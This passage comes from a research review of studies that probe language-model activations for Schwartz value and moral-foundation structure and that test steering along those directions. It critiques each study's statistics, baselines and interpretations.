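Every method scored lower on the instruction-tuned model than on the base model. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that training a model to act as an assistant weakens the value structure it learned in pretraining. But they tested only one pair of models, and one of their own measures barely changed. The separation score for SAS was 0.395 before tuning and 0.393 after, so families and opposing groups remained about equally far apart. The drop in the rank correlation must therefore come largely from the order of the other pairs.

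Model size had a more consistent effect. The table gives the correlations for difference-in-means vectors in three families of base models. B stands for billions of parameters.

| Family | Correlation by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8B), 0.34 (2B), 0.41 (4B), 0.46 (9B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7B), 0.31 (14B), 0.33 (32B) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.13 (1B), 0.30 (4B), 0.41 (12B) |

SphericalSteer scores show the same rise in both Qwen families, but the method uses the difference in means as its target, so they don't independently confirm the trend. SAS scores rise from 0.46 to 0.51 between the 2B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5. Scores for raw activations stay between 0.14 and 0.22 in the Qwen models and do not rise steadily with size. Larger models may organize values more like the circle, or they may just represent the texts more accurately, which would make the vectors less noisy.

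Across families, larger models don't reliably score higher. Gemma-4-31B scores 0.38, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Falcon scores 0.20, Qwen2.5 0.24, Mistral 0.32, Llama-3.1 0.37 and Qwen3.5 0.46. Abootorabi and colleagues infer that newer models usually arrange values more faithfully. But when they compare steering methods, they report 0.50 for the same Llama model with the same method, which would put it ahead of Qwen3.5. This unexplained gap of 0.13 within one model is larger than several of the gaps between families, so the ranking of families isn't reliable.

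### New samples, paraphrases and shared labels

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the extraction on three altered datasets. The first had 200 new examples per value, the second had paraphrased versions of the original examples, and the third had more single-label arguments (about half of the total). Each cell in the table gives the correlation for Qwen3.5-9B-Base and then for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Original | New sample | Paraphrased | More single labels |
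|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.31 / 0.34 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.43 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.13 |

The three output-optimized methods do not exceed 0.12 on any of these datasets, so the split between the two types of method is robust. New examples and new wording have little effect on the difference-in-means vectors. The advantage of SAS is less robust, since it nearly disappears on the new sample for Qwen, reverses after paraphrasing, and never appears on Llama.

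The labels matter more. With more single-label examples, the correlation falls by almost a third for difference in means on Qwen and by about 40 percent for SAS.

Shared labels can greatly increase the measured similarity between two values. Suppose achievement and power had perpendicular directions, *a* and *p*, each of length 1. If half of the texts for each value also expressed the other, the average of the achievement texts would point along *a* + 0.5*p* and the average of the power texts along *p* + 0.5*a*. These averages would have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although *a* and *p* have a similarity of 0.

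The overlap would produce a circle if people tend to express neighbouring values together, and there is evidence that they do. *Value Faces* (2026) reports ratings of the values people showed in conversations. Ratings for neighbouring values had an average correlation of 0.26, which fell steadily with distance around the circle to −0.17 for opposite values. For example, conversations that scored high on stimulation tended to score high on hedonism and low on conformity.

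Abootorabi and colleagues note that the raw-activation baseline also fell in the single-label test, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen. They take this as a sign that the correlations fell because the sample changed, not because of anything specific to steering. But if shared labels had inflated the correlations, the baseline would fall too, since averages over texts that express the same two values will be similar whether or not the researchers subtract anything. The remaining correlations, 0.31 to 0.44 for the three strongest methods, are better estimates of the match than the headline figures, though the sample still includes many examples with several labels.

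### A circle or four clusters

The reported p-values are too small. For difference in means on Qwen, Abootorabi and colleagues give a probability of about 2 in 100 billion that a correlation so large would arise by chance. Their calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, but all the pairs come from 20 vectors. A large error in the hedonism vector, for example, would distort all 19 pairs that include it.

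A better test shuffles the names of the 20 values, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often a shuffled circle fits as well as the real one. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes the general procedure for comparing two sets of pairwise distances. *RANDALL* describes a program that applies the same kind of test to predicted orders, including circular models of colour perception and vocational interests. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a related control in detecting values in text. It compares the Schwartz circle with a circle of the same 19 values in random order.

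By a rough calculation, shuffling the names of 20 values would nearly always give a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2. Correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 would therefore very probably remain significant, but the 0.20 for SphericalSteer on the instruction-tuned model might not.

A score above chance doesn't establish a circle. If variants of the same value, such as the two kinds of benevolence, were the most similar pairs and all other pairs were ordered at random, the score would be about 0.14. If every pair within one of Schwartz's four groups were more similar than any pair from different groups, and the order were otherwise random, the score would be about 0.44. That is almost the same as the score for the difference-in-means vectors, although the groups would have no particular arrangement. This second example puts hedonism with openness to change, face with self-enhancement and humility with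 conservation.

Real vectors are unlikely to cluster perfectly by group, so a score near 0.5 probably reflects some order between groups as well. The average cosine similarity at each distance would be more informative than a single correlation. With four separate clusters, this average would level off after about five steps, because no two values in the same group are further apart than that. On a circle, it would keep falling until the tenth step.

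*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a circular-order score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, for the value representations in a trained verifier network. The score depends on how many pairs are out of order, so 0.75 should be compared with the roughly 0.5 that a random order would score. The network also tended to confuse achievement with self-direction, which Schwartz's theory puts in different groups.

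### Ten values in a plane

Han and colleagues looked for the circle in three instruction-tuned models, using 10 values instead of 20. Each value had two vectors, one from ordinary responses and one from prompted responses, and they tested the axis that the two vectors shared.

Han and colleagues first applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two components accounted for 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten axes. Ten points can vary in nine dimensions, and an even spread would put only 22 percent of the variation in the first two, so a two-dimensional map loses relatively little. On this map, the values formed clusters that resembled Schwartz's four groups. The pattern disappeared when they made the same map from the axes on which the two vectors differ.

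However, a map that looks circular is weak evidence of a circular structure. In *Interpersonal Personality Measures Show Circumplex Structure Based on New Psychometric Criteria*, Acton and Revelle complain that researchers have often judged circles by an "eyeball test" instead of checking properties such as whether the points are equally spaced and equally far from the centre.

Han and colleagues measured the fit using Procrustes analysis, which rotates and resizes a map to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible and gives the quality of the match as an *R*² between 0 and 1. They included two baselines: random perpendicular directions, and the real axes with their value names shuffled.

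| Model | Points | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four groups | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Four groups | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ten values | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The four groups reach an *R*² of 0.6 to 0.7, but random directions already reach 0.53 to 0.56. Four points are easy to fit to a circle because they can go around it in only three different orders, so random labels give the right order a third of the time. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the shared axes and the random directions overlap in all three models, though only barely in Qwen2.5-7B.

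Ten values are a harder test because they have 181,440 possible orders. The shared axes clearly beat random directions in Qwen2.5-7B, but only about match them in the other two models.

In all three models, the real names fit the circle better than shuffled names do on average, and Han and colleagues conclude that the order is not random. Shuffling tests the order more directly than random directions do, because it keeps the map and changes only which value goes where. Random directions may fit better than shuffled names because they spread out evenly, which suits a circle regardless of the order. But the intervals for shuffled names are very narrow, for example 0.160 to 0.181 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they appear to describe the average over many shuffles. Individual shuffles of ten points must vary much more. Testing the order requires the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real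 names, which a comparison of averages doesn't provide.

The results therefore support a rough arrangement of the values by group in the larger Qwen model, but they provide little evidence about the order of the ten values in the other two models. Shared labels may also affect this test, because one response can express both benevolence and universalism and so contribute to both vectors.

### The circle in questionnaire answers

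Researchers can also look for the circle in a model's questionnaire answers, as psychologists do with people. Rozen and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, 300 times with each of five prompts. They treated each completed questionnaire as one respondent and correlated the 19 values across respondents. They used multidimensional scaling, which places highly correlated values close together on a flat map, and compared each map with one based on data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

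The plain questionnaire did not produce a human-like circle. The squared distances between the model and human maps summed to between 0.42 and 0.92, where 0 is a perfect match. The models' answers varied little from one run to the next, and they often answered items for the same value inconsistently. GPT-4 ranked conformity to rules first and caring benevolence 18th, whereas people rank conformity to rules 16th and caring benevolence first.

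The circle appeared once the prompt emphasized a value by telling the model to answer as a person who is, for example, "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". Rozen and colleagues call this value anchoring. The sums fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 in all six models. Names, invented personas and demographic details usually gave a worse match, although a few combinations came close.

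Each prompt mentions only one value but affects the scores for all 19. The mentioned value, called the anchor, scores highest, its neighbours score nearly as high, and scores fall with distance around the circle. The average pattern follows a smooth wave in every model except Gemma-2-9B. When researchers pool answers from 19 anchors, neighbouring values rise and fall together, which produces the circle.

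The circle is much clearer in the models' answers than in their directions. In the test by Han and colleagues, the ten axes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit the circle no better than random directions, yet the model gives answers close to the human pattern when it has an anchor. A weak circle among a model's directions therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks knowledge of how values go together. The same caution applies to the drop after instruction tuning, because the Llama models that Rozen and colleagues tested are also instruction-tuned.

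The anchored answers show only that a model can work out what else a person with a given value would care about. The model could infer this from the meaning of the items, the behaviour of people in its training data, or published descriptions of Schwartz's theory. The circle is missing from answers given without an anchor, so those answers give no sign that the model has a stable set of priorities of its own.

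### Word meaning as an explanation

People can produce something close to the circle without saying what they value. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to compare the meanings of values. In the first of seven studies, 109 students rated the similarity of all 120 pairs of 16 values, from "completely different" to "extremely similar". In other studies, participants sorted values into piles or arranged them in space. The resulting maps of the values broadly agreed with Schwartz's model.

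Two values can be similar in meaning without being similarly important to people. Coelho and colleagues cite earlier work by Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, who found only a modest correlation (−0.26) between how similar two values are in meaning and how differently people rate their importance.

The text of the questionnaire is also enough to recover much of the human pattern. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) did not ask models to answer the 57 items of the PVQ-RR. They converted the items into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. At first, nearly all the items looked similar, and the negative correlations that the theory requires were missing. Those correlations appeared once the researchers subtracted the average embedding from each item's embedding, the same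 centring used in the test of 20 directions.

With the best of five embedding models, the similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with those in human data and explained 55 percent of their variation. The resulting map was roughly circular, and its two dimensions had similarities of 0.88 and 0.82 with those of the human map, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.46 for value directions, which was measured against an ideal circle without the uneven gaps in the human data. The questionnaire is available online, so the embedding models may have seen it in training. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they didn't tell the models the purpose of the exercise.

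A model could plausibly learn such a circle from text alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies why language models represent the months of the year as a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them, and the paper proves that this regularity produces a circle in word-embedding models. The circle persists even if every sentence that mentions two months together is removed, because other words also carry information about the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, such as those among the chords in Bach's chorales, and suggests that the activations of large language models may follow the same rule.

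Neither work tests values. But if people mention neighbouring values together more often than opposing ones, as the conversation ratings in *Value Faces* suggest, a model trained to predict text could acquire a rough circle in the same way. Its activations would then contain a circle that reflects how people write about values rather than which values the model favours.

To test how much the language model's own activations contribute, researchers could run the value-aligned and contrasting answers through a separate embedding model, subtract and centre the averages in the same way, and compute the same rank correlation. A result near 0.46 would mean that the texts alone account for the match.

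## Whether moral foundations have separate directions

Moral foundations theory does not predict a circle, so researchers test the simpler claims that each foundation has its own direction and that these directions fall into the individualizing and binding families. Language models distinguish most of the foundations, although the differences are small in everyday text and loyalty is hard to tell from authority. The evidence for the two families is weak and depends on how researchers group the foundations.

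### Vignette directions tested on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues extracted directions for five foundations in 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3-30B and Mistral-7B. They built the directions from one-sentence scenes and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, using only posts with a single, confident label. A direction that captured only the style of the scenes would fail on the Reddit posts.

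Each post gets a score, which is the dot product of its last-token activation with the foundation's direction. The researchers then compare the scores of posts about the foundation, *A*, with the scores of a non-moral baseline group, *B*:

*D* = *W*(*A*, *B*) / *s*

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the scores in one group must move to match the distribution of the other. *s* is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. Dividing *W* by *s* makes the result comparable across models whose activations differ in length.

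Suppose three care posts score 2, 4 and 6, and three baseline posts score 1, 3 and 5. Each baseline score has to move up by 1 to match a care score, so *W* is 1. The standard deviation within each group is 2, so *D* is 0.5. A second measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random care post scores higher than a random baseline post. The care post scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

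Across all 35 combinations of the seven base models and five foundations, *D* ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 and the AUC was above 0.55. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate from the baseline, with a median *D* of 0.39 and a median AUC of 0.61. Loyalty was the hardest, with medians of 0.24 and 0.56. If the scores followed two bell curves, a *D* of 0.24 would mean the curves overlapped by about 90 percent. The directions therefore carry some information about ordinary moral language but would classify individual posts poorly.

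The 35 out of 35 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yu and colleagues report the layer with the largest *D* for each combination and consider only layers where posts about the foundation score higher than the baseline. A foundation is therefore unlikely to fail the test unless its *D* is very small. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, posts about the foundation scored lower than the baseline at a third of the layers on average, and the loyalty scores stayed near zero throughout the late layers.

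The non-moral baseline is also a limitation because a single direction for moral content in general would separate posts about all five foundations from non-moral posts. The 35 results therefore show that the directions pick up moral content, but testing whether the foundations have separate directions requires comparing the foundations with one another.

### Changes after post-training

Yu and colleagues conclude that models acquire moral structure in pretraining and that post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, only modifies it. The effect differed by model family:

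| Model | Change in *D* after post-training |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care rose by 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity rose by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five foundations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-30B | Mild changes, mostly falls |

These comparisons use the layer where the base model scored highest, which puts the instruction-tuned model at a disadvantage. The instruction-tuned model may score highest at a different layer, and part of the base model's lead at the chosen layer may be due to chance. The increases in Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than the decreases in Qwen. When Yu and colleagues compared the models at their own best layers, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models typically scored lower than or close to their base models.

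Post-training also made the directions more consistent in Llama. The share of layers with reversed scores fell from 33 to 4 percent in the 8B model and from 25 to 3 percent in the 70B model. This share changed much less in other model families.

In the Schwartz test, every method matched the circle less well after instruction tuning, but these results cast doubt on whether that would hold for other model families. The test compared one pair of Qwen models, and Qwen is the family in which post-training also tends to weaken the moral directions. The effect may be specific to how Qwen's developers train their assistants.

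Findings on model size also differ between the two theories. Larger Qwen2.5 models matched the Schwartz circle better, but Yu and colleagues found that the larger models' moral directions separated posts less well and reversed more often in the middle layers.

### Features within a foundation

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the foundation directions into narrower features in four models: both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen3-30B. They examined the ten closest features at every fourth layer.

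In Llama, the similarity between features and directions peaked in the middle of the network, at layer 19 in the base model and layer 15 in the assistant. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was high at layer 3, dropped in the middle layers and peaked at layer 23.

Yu and colleagues split care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into physical suffering and emotional distress, but the evidence is good for physical suffering and doubtful for emotional distress. One feature at layer 23 responds to graphic descriptions of suffering, and features at other layers respond to massacres and concentration camps. The feature they cite for emotional distress, however, appears in their own list as an authority feature about organizational management. The closest match for emotional distress in that list is a feature that responds to discussions of tragedies such as school shootings.

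Many of the other features respond to topics rather than moral judgments. The authority features include one for job titles containing "assistant", and the fairness features include one for the quality of medical evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a care feature responds to descriptions of low-calorie food. Human reviewers corrected about 8 percent of the labels GPT-5.1 proposed.

No feature in any of the four models received a confident loyalty label. Yu and colleagues attribute this to their sample of web documents, which may have contained too few relevant passages. The models may instead represent loyalty less distinctly, since it was also the hardest foundation to separate on Reddit.

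### Which foundations lie close together

To compare foundations with each other, Yu and colleagues built a direction for each pair by subtracting the activations for one foundation's scenes from those for the other's. They then measured how far apart Reddit posts about the two foundations fell along this direction, again using the best layer.

Loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in all 14 models, with *D* ranging from 0.06 in Mistral-7B-Instruct to 0.27 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Choosing the best layer can only raise *D*, which makes these low values convincing. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in every model except the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models, with partial exceptions only in the Qwen3-30B family. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, *D* was 0.82 between sanctity and authority but 0.07 between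 loyalty and authority.

Fairness, loyalty and authority form a loose group, with care on one side and sanctity on another. This doesn't match the two families, which would put care close to fairness, and sanctity close to loyalty and authority. People's answers often don't fall into these families either, so the mismatch doesn't make the models unlike people.

Yu and colleagues suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority are close because pretraining and post-training both reward compliance. The three foundations form an especially tight group in some assistants, but the same general pattern appears in most base models, so assistant training can't be its main cause. A simpler possibility is that people often discuss rules, groups and leaders together. Nobody has tested either explanation.

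A small *D* also means only that a direction built from short scenes fails to separate two groups of Reddit posts, not that two directions are the same. The labelled posts may overlap in subject matter, or the scenes may depict loyalty differently from how Reddit users discuss it. Measuring the angles between directions, or testing them on the same kind of text they were built from, can help distinguish these possibilities.

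### Six probes and a shared component

In an August 2026 study, Reblitz-Richardson measured the angles between probe directions for six foundations, including liberty. He used three base models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which activates only part of its network for each token. All six probes perfectly separated moral sentences from their neutral counterparts at some layer, but the test sets had at most 16 sentences each.

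The table gives the cosine similarities between the six directions at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B. They would be close to 1 if the model merely detected moral content, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
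| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average similarity between the moral foundations' directions is 0.26, so the directions are distinct but share a component. To check whether any set of probes would share one, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, grammatical number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013, so comparing marked sentences with neutral ones does not automatically produce a shared component. The component shared by the moral directions might still represent emotional intensity, since moral sentences are often emotional, and he has not run a control for that.

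The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects how similar the directions look. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with one common set of 40 neutral sentences, instead of a matched set for each concept, the average similarity rose to 0.53. Yu and colleagues subtract the same social convention scenes from every foundation in their main test, which probably makes the directions look more alike than the foundations are. Their comparisons between pairs of foundations avoid this problem because they leave out the convention scenes.

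The similarities match two of the findings on Reddit posts. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair, and fairness is slightly closer to authority than to care. But the cosine between loyalty and authority is 0.33, an angle of about 71 degrees, so the two directions are far from identical. The two fairness similarities differ by only 0.03, which could easily be noise because each probe was trained on just 32 pairs of sentences.

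Reblitz-Richardson found no sign that the foundations form two families, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. At layer 7, the average similarity is 0.265 within the families and 0.260 between them. He also compared this division with the other nine ways to split six foundations into two groups of three. With only ten possible splits, even ranking first would have given a p-value of 0.10, so the test could not have confirmed the families at the usual 0.05 threshold. However, their division never ranked above fourth at any layer.

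Sanctity is less clearly separate from the other foundations than it is on Reddit. Care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable, either people or sacred things. But their similarity is below average at layer 7, so the pairing is too unstable to support much interpretation.

The shared component forms early in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B from its first 36,000 training steps. At the start, the average similarity was 0.06 and probe accuracy was at chance. By step 5,000, the similarity had peaked at 0.34 and accuracy had reached 97 percent. The similarity then fell slowly to 0.29. The model seems to quickly learn what moral sentences have in common, then separate the foundations a little further.

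He also examined dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller to spare them hours of pain. He used 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and trained a new probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from neutral sentences. On average, the two relevant foundation directions accounted for about 12 percent of the squared length of a dilemma direction at its best layer, compared with about 4 percent for pairs of unrelated foundations.

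The direction for a dilemma between care and authority is therefore partly a combination of the care and authority directions. Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remaining 88 percent as a representation of the conflict itself, which goes beyond the evidence. Each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs of sentences, so much of its direction may be noise or reflect the details of the stories.

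### A positive result for the families

In contrast, Abootorabi and colleagues report that the directions do show the two families. They extracted directions for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and computed

family separation = average cosine within families − average cosine between families

A positive number means that foundations in the same family have more similar directions.

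| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (CAA) | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| Sparse activation steering (SAS) | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| ODESteer | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| OPT | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| COLD-Steer | −0.006 | −0.028 |
| BiPO | −0.029 | 0.023 |
| Raw activations | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The first four methods, which use activation differences, score from about 0.04 to 0.10. The three output-optimized methods score near zero, as they did on the Schwartz circle. The difference between the two types of method therefore appears for moral foundations as well as Schwartz values.

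The evidence for the families themselves is weaker. Abootorabi and colleagues report no p-value, and a test that shuffled the names could not produce a p-value below about 0.07, because there are only 15 possible pairs of foundations.

Model choice alone cannot explain the apparent conflict with Yu and colleagues, because both studies include the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. At least three other explanations are possible, but no one has tested any of them.

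Family separation is an average, so it can be positive even when some pairs contradict the theory. Six of the seven within-family pairs are between the four binding foundations, so the score depends mostly on how similar those four are.

In Reblitz-Richardson's table, the separation between families depends heavily on how the foundations are grouped. It is 0.005 with liberty in the individualizing family and 0.05 with liberty in the binding family. The second grouping has families of two and four foundations, the same sizes that Abootorabi and colleagues use, and its separation is within their range, although fairness is still closer to authority than to care. Grouping care and sanctity together, which is not a family in moral foundations theory, would also give a separation of 0.05. A positive separation of this size is therefore compatible with the arrangement that Yu and colleagues found.

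Yu and colleagues have one fairness category, while Abootorabi and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality and put proportionality in the binding family with authority. Many scenes of unfairness show someone cheating to get a reward they haven't earned, which violates proportionality more than equality. If most of the fairness scenes are of this kind, then finding fairness close to authority agrees with Abootorabi and colleagues' grouping, and the two studies differ mainly in what they call fairness.

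Yu and colleagues derive their directions from scenes of wrongdoing and use Reddit posts only for testing, while Abootorabi and colleagues derive theirs from posts in the same Reddit corpus. People may discuss loyalty, authority and sanctity (the binding foundations) together on Reddit even if scenes that violate them are quite different. If so, these foundations would look more alike in directions derived from Reddit posts than in directions derived from scenes of wrongdoing.

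Researchers could check the second explanation by splitting the scenes into violations of equality and violations of proportionality, then repeating the comparisons. They could check the third by applying the same measure to directions from both datasets in one model.

### Probes in English and Chinese

If a foundation has a direction that represents a concept and not just certain words, a probe trained in one language should also work in another. Hu and colleagues tested this with English and Chinese sentences in a Llama-3.1 model. Within each language, a ten-class probe distinguished the foundations fairly well, with 65.6 percent accuracy in English and about 63 percent in Chinese.

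The probe may partly be detecting the dictionary words in the sentences. However, its accuracy was lower in the earliest layers, which mostly process individual words, and peaked in the middle of the network. This suggests the probe uses more than the words alone.

The probe's results also fit the pattern in the other studies. Its confidence was highest for sanctity, and it often confused authority with loyalty. Hu and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the same kind of sentence, so a mismatch between scenes and Reddit posts can't be the only reason the two foundations are hard to separate.

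For the comparison between languages, they trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each of the ten classes in each language. They then tested every probe on the other language and calculated

δ = accuracy from English to Chinese − accuracy from Chinese to English

A positive δ means that the English probe works better on Chinese than the Chinese probe does on English. Some differences were large, with δ about 0.30 for the virtue of sanctity and 0.22 for the virtue of authority, but −0.28 for care and −0.29 for betrayal, the vice of loyalty. Probes for the vice of sanctity transferred well in both directions, while those for the vices of fairness and authority and the virtue of loyalty transferred poorly in both.

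Hu and colleagues attribute the differences to culture. They suggest that the Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian ideal of *ren*, a broad form of benevolence, so a Chinese probe detects English care but an English probe misses part of the Chinese concept. They also suggest that the English representation of sanctity draws on a wider range of religious texts. These explanations are conjectures, since the experiment did not vary or measure any of these influences.

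A more ordinary explanation is that the datasets differ. They use different dictionaries, and their sentences are not translations of each other. The Chinese examples of care include greeting an elderly neighbour, while an English example is about working as a caregiver. There are also 11,014 Chinese samples and only 4,208 English ones, which may help the Chinese probes but can't explain why the English probes transfer better for sanctity and authority.

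Differences in transfer can arise even if both languages use the same direction. Suppose English sentences score 2 if they express care and 0 if they don't, while Chinese sentences score 6 and 0. A probe places its threshold halfway between the two groups, at 1 for English and 3 for Chinese. The English probe classifies every Chinese sentence correctly. The Chinese probe misses every English sentence that expresses care, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50 percent. δ would be 0.5 because the signal is stronger in Chinese, even though neither language has a broader concept.

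Comparing AUCs instead of accuracies would remove this problem, since the AUC does not depend on a threshold. Using the same sentences, translated, in both languages would remove the difference in vocabulary and subject matter. The current results support some sharing of moral directions between English and Chinese, but they don't show which language has the richer concept.

### Moral pluralism and the harm account

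Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions support moral pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct foundations, over the harm account. The results don't show which theory is right, even if a model's activations could provide evidence about human psychology.

A single axis of perceived harm could pass the main Reddit test, because posts about all five foundations might score higher on harm than non-moral posts. The comparisons between foundations rule out a model that represents only the amount of harm. They are still compatible with the harm account, which allows the foundations to differ in other ways.

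Separate directions are also very common. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for tense, topic and grammatical number were more separate than those for the moral foundations, so separate directions alone don't show that people have distinct moral foundations. The component that the moral directions share could represent harm, but it could also represent wrongdoing in general or emotional intensity.

The argument would also count against the theory it is meant to support. If separate directions are evidence for separate foundations, then the difficulty of separating loyalty from authority in all 14 models is evidence that the two are one foundation. Yu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They say the relations among the foundations don't directly test the theory as an account of human moral cognition, and that it is unclear how their results relate to the harm account. The same caution should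 apply to their claim about pluralism.

A more informative experiment would measure harm directly. Researchers could ask people how much harm they see in each scene and how wrong they think it is, then extract a direction for perceived harm from the model. If the foundation directions still predicted the model's judgments of wrongness after the harm direction was removed, those judgments would depend on more than harm. Testing whether the same is true of people would require evidence from their own judgments, including whether they condemn acts in which they see no victim.

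## Steering and answers to value questionnaires

Researchers test whether a value direction affects a model's answers by adding it to the activations while the model fills in a questionnaire. The score for the target value usually rises, by about half the scale in the strongest results. The rise is much smaller when the model answers in its own words. Researchers also chose their steering settings using the same questionnaires whose results they report.

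### Two precursors from 2024

Two studies from 2024 came close to this test. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, gave models the 21-item PVQ but tried to steer them with words in the prompt. They added the name of a value, such as "universalism", and measured how much the answers changed. When they ranked the names by the size of this effect, unrelated values ranked higher than the value that the item measures, and they concluded that the models were not steerable to Schwartz's values. This result applies to single words, whereas the full descriptions that Rozen and colleagues later put in their prompts produced the expected pattern of answers.

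*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) changes the activations of a small model, Gemma-2B, instead of its prompt. The method, SARA, compares the activations for a question with those for two short statements, one to imitate and one to avoid. It then multiplies the question's activations by 1 + λ, where λ is their similarity to the first statement minus their similarity to the second. For example, similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a multiplier of 1.2. SARA scales the existing activations up or down, whereas the later studies add a fixed vector.

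Tlaie used SARA to steer the model in both directions between two statements, one saying that only consequences matter in a moral decision and the other that only duties matter. On a dilemma about a parent who has committed a crime, steering changed the model's reasons but not its decision to report the parent. Tlaie also gave the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire to several models, but only without steering, so the study doesn't show whether SARA changes foundation scores.

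### From an answer to a score

Researchers prompt the model with a questionnaire item and its possible answers, once with the direction added and once without. They measure the effect of steering as the difference between the two scores.

Han and colleagues ask the model to choose a phrase, such as "Not like me at all", which corresponds to a number from 1 to 6. They add the vector at every token and average the results over three ways of wording the prompt. Yu and colleagues add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, and the model doesn't write anything. They take the probabilities that the model assigns to the ratings 1 to 5 as its next token and compute the expected rating:

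*S* = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

Suppose the item is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and researchers steer along a fairness direction at two strengths. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Rating | No steering | Weak steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
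| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Expected rating | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| Most likely rating | 3 | 3 | 4 |

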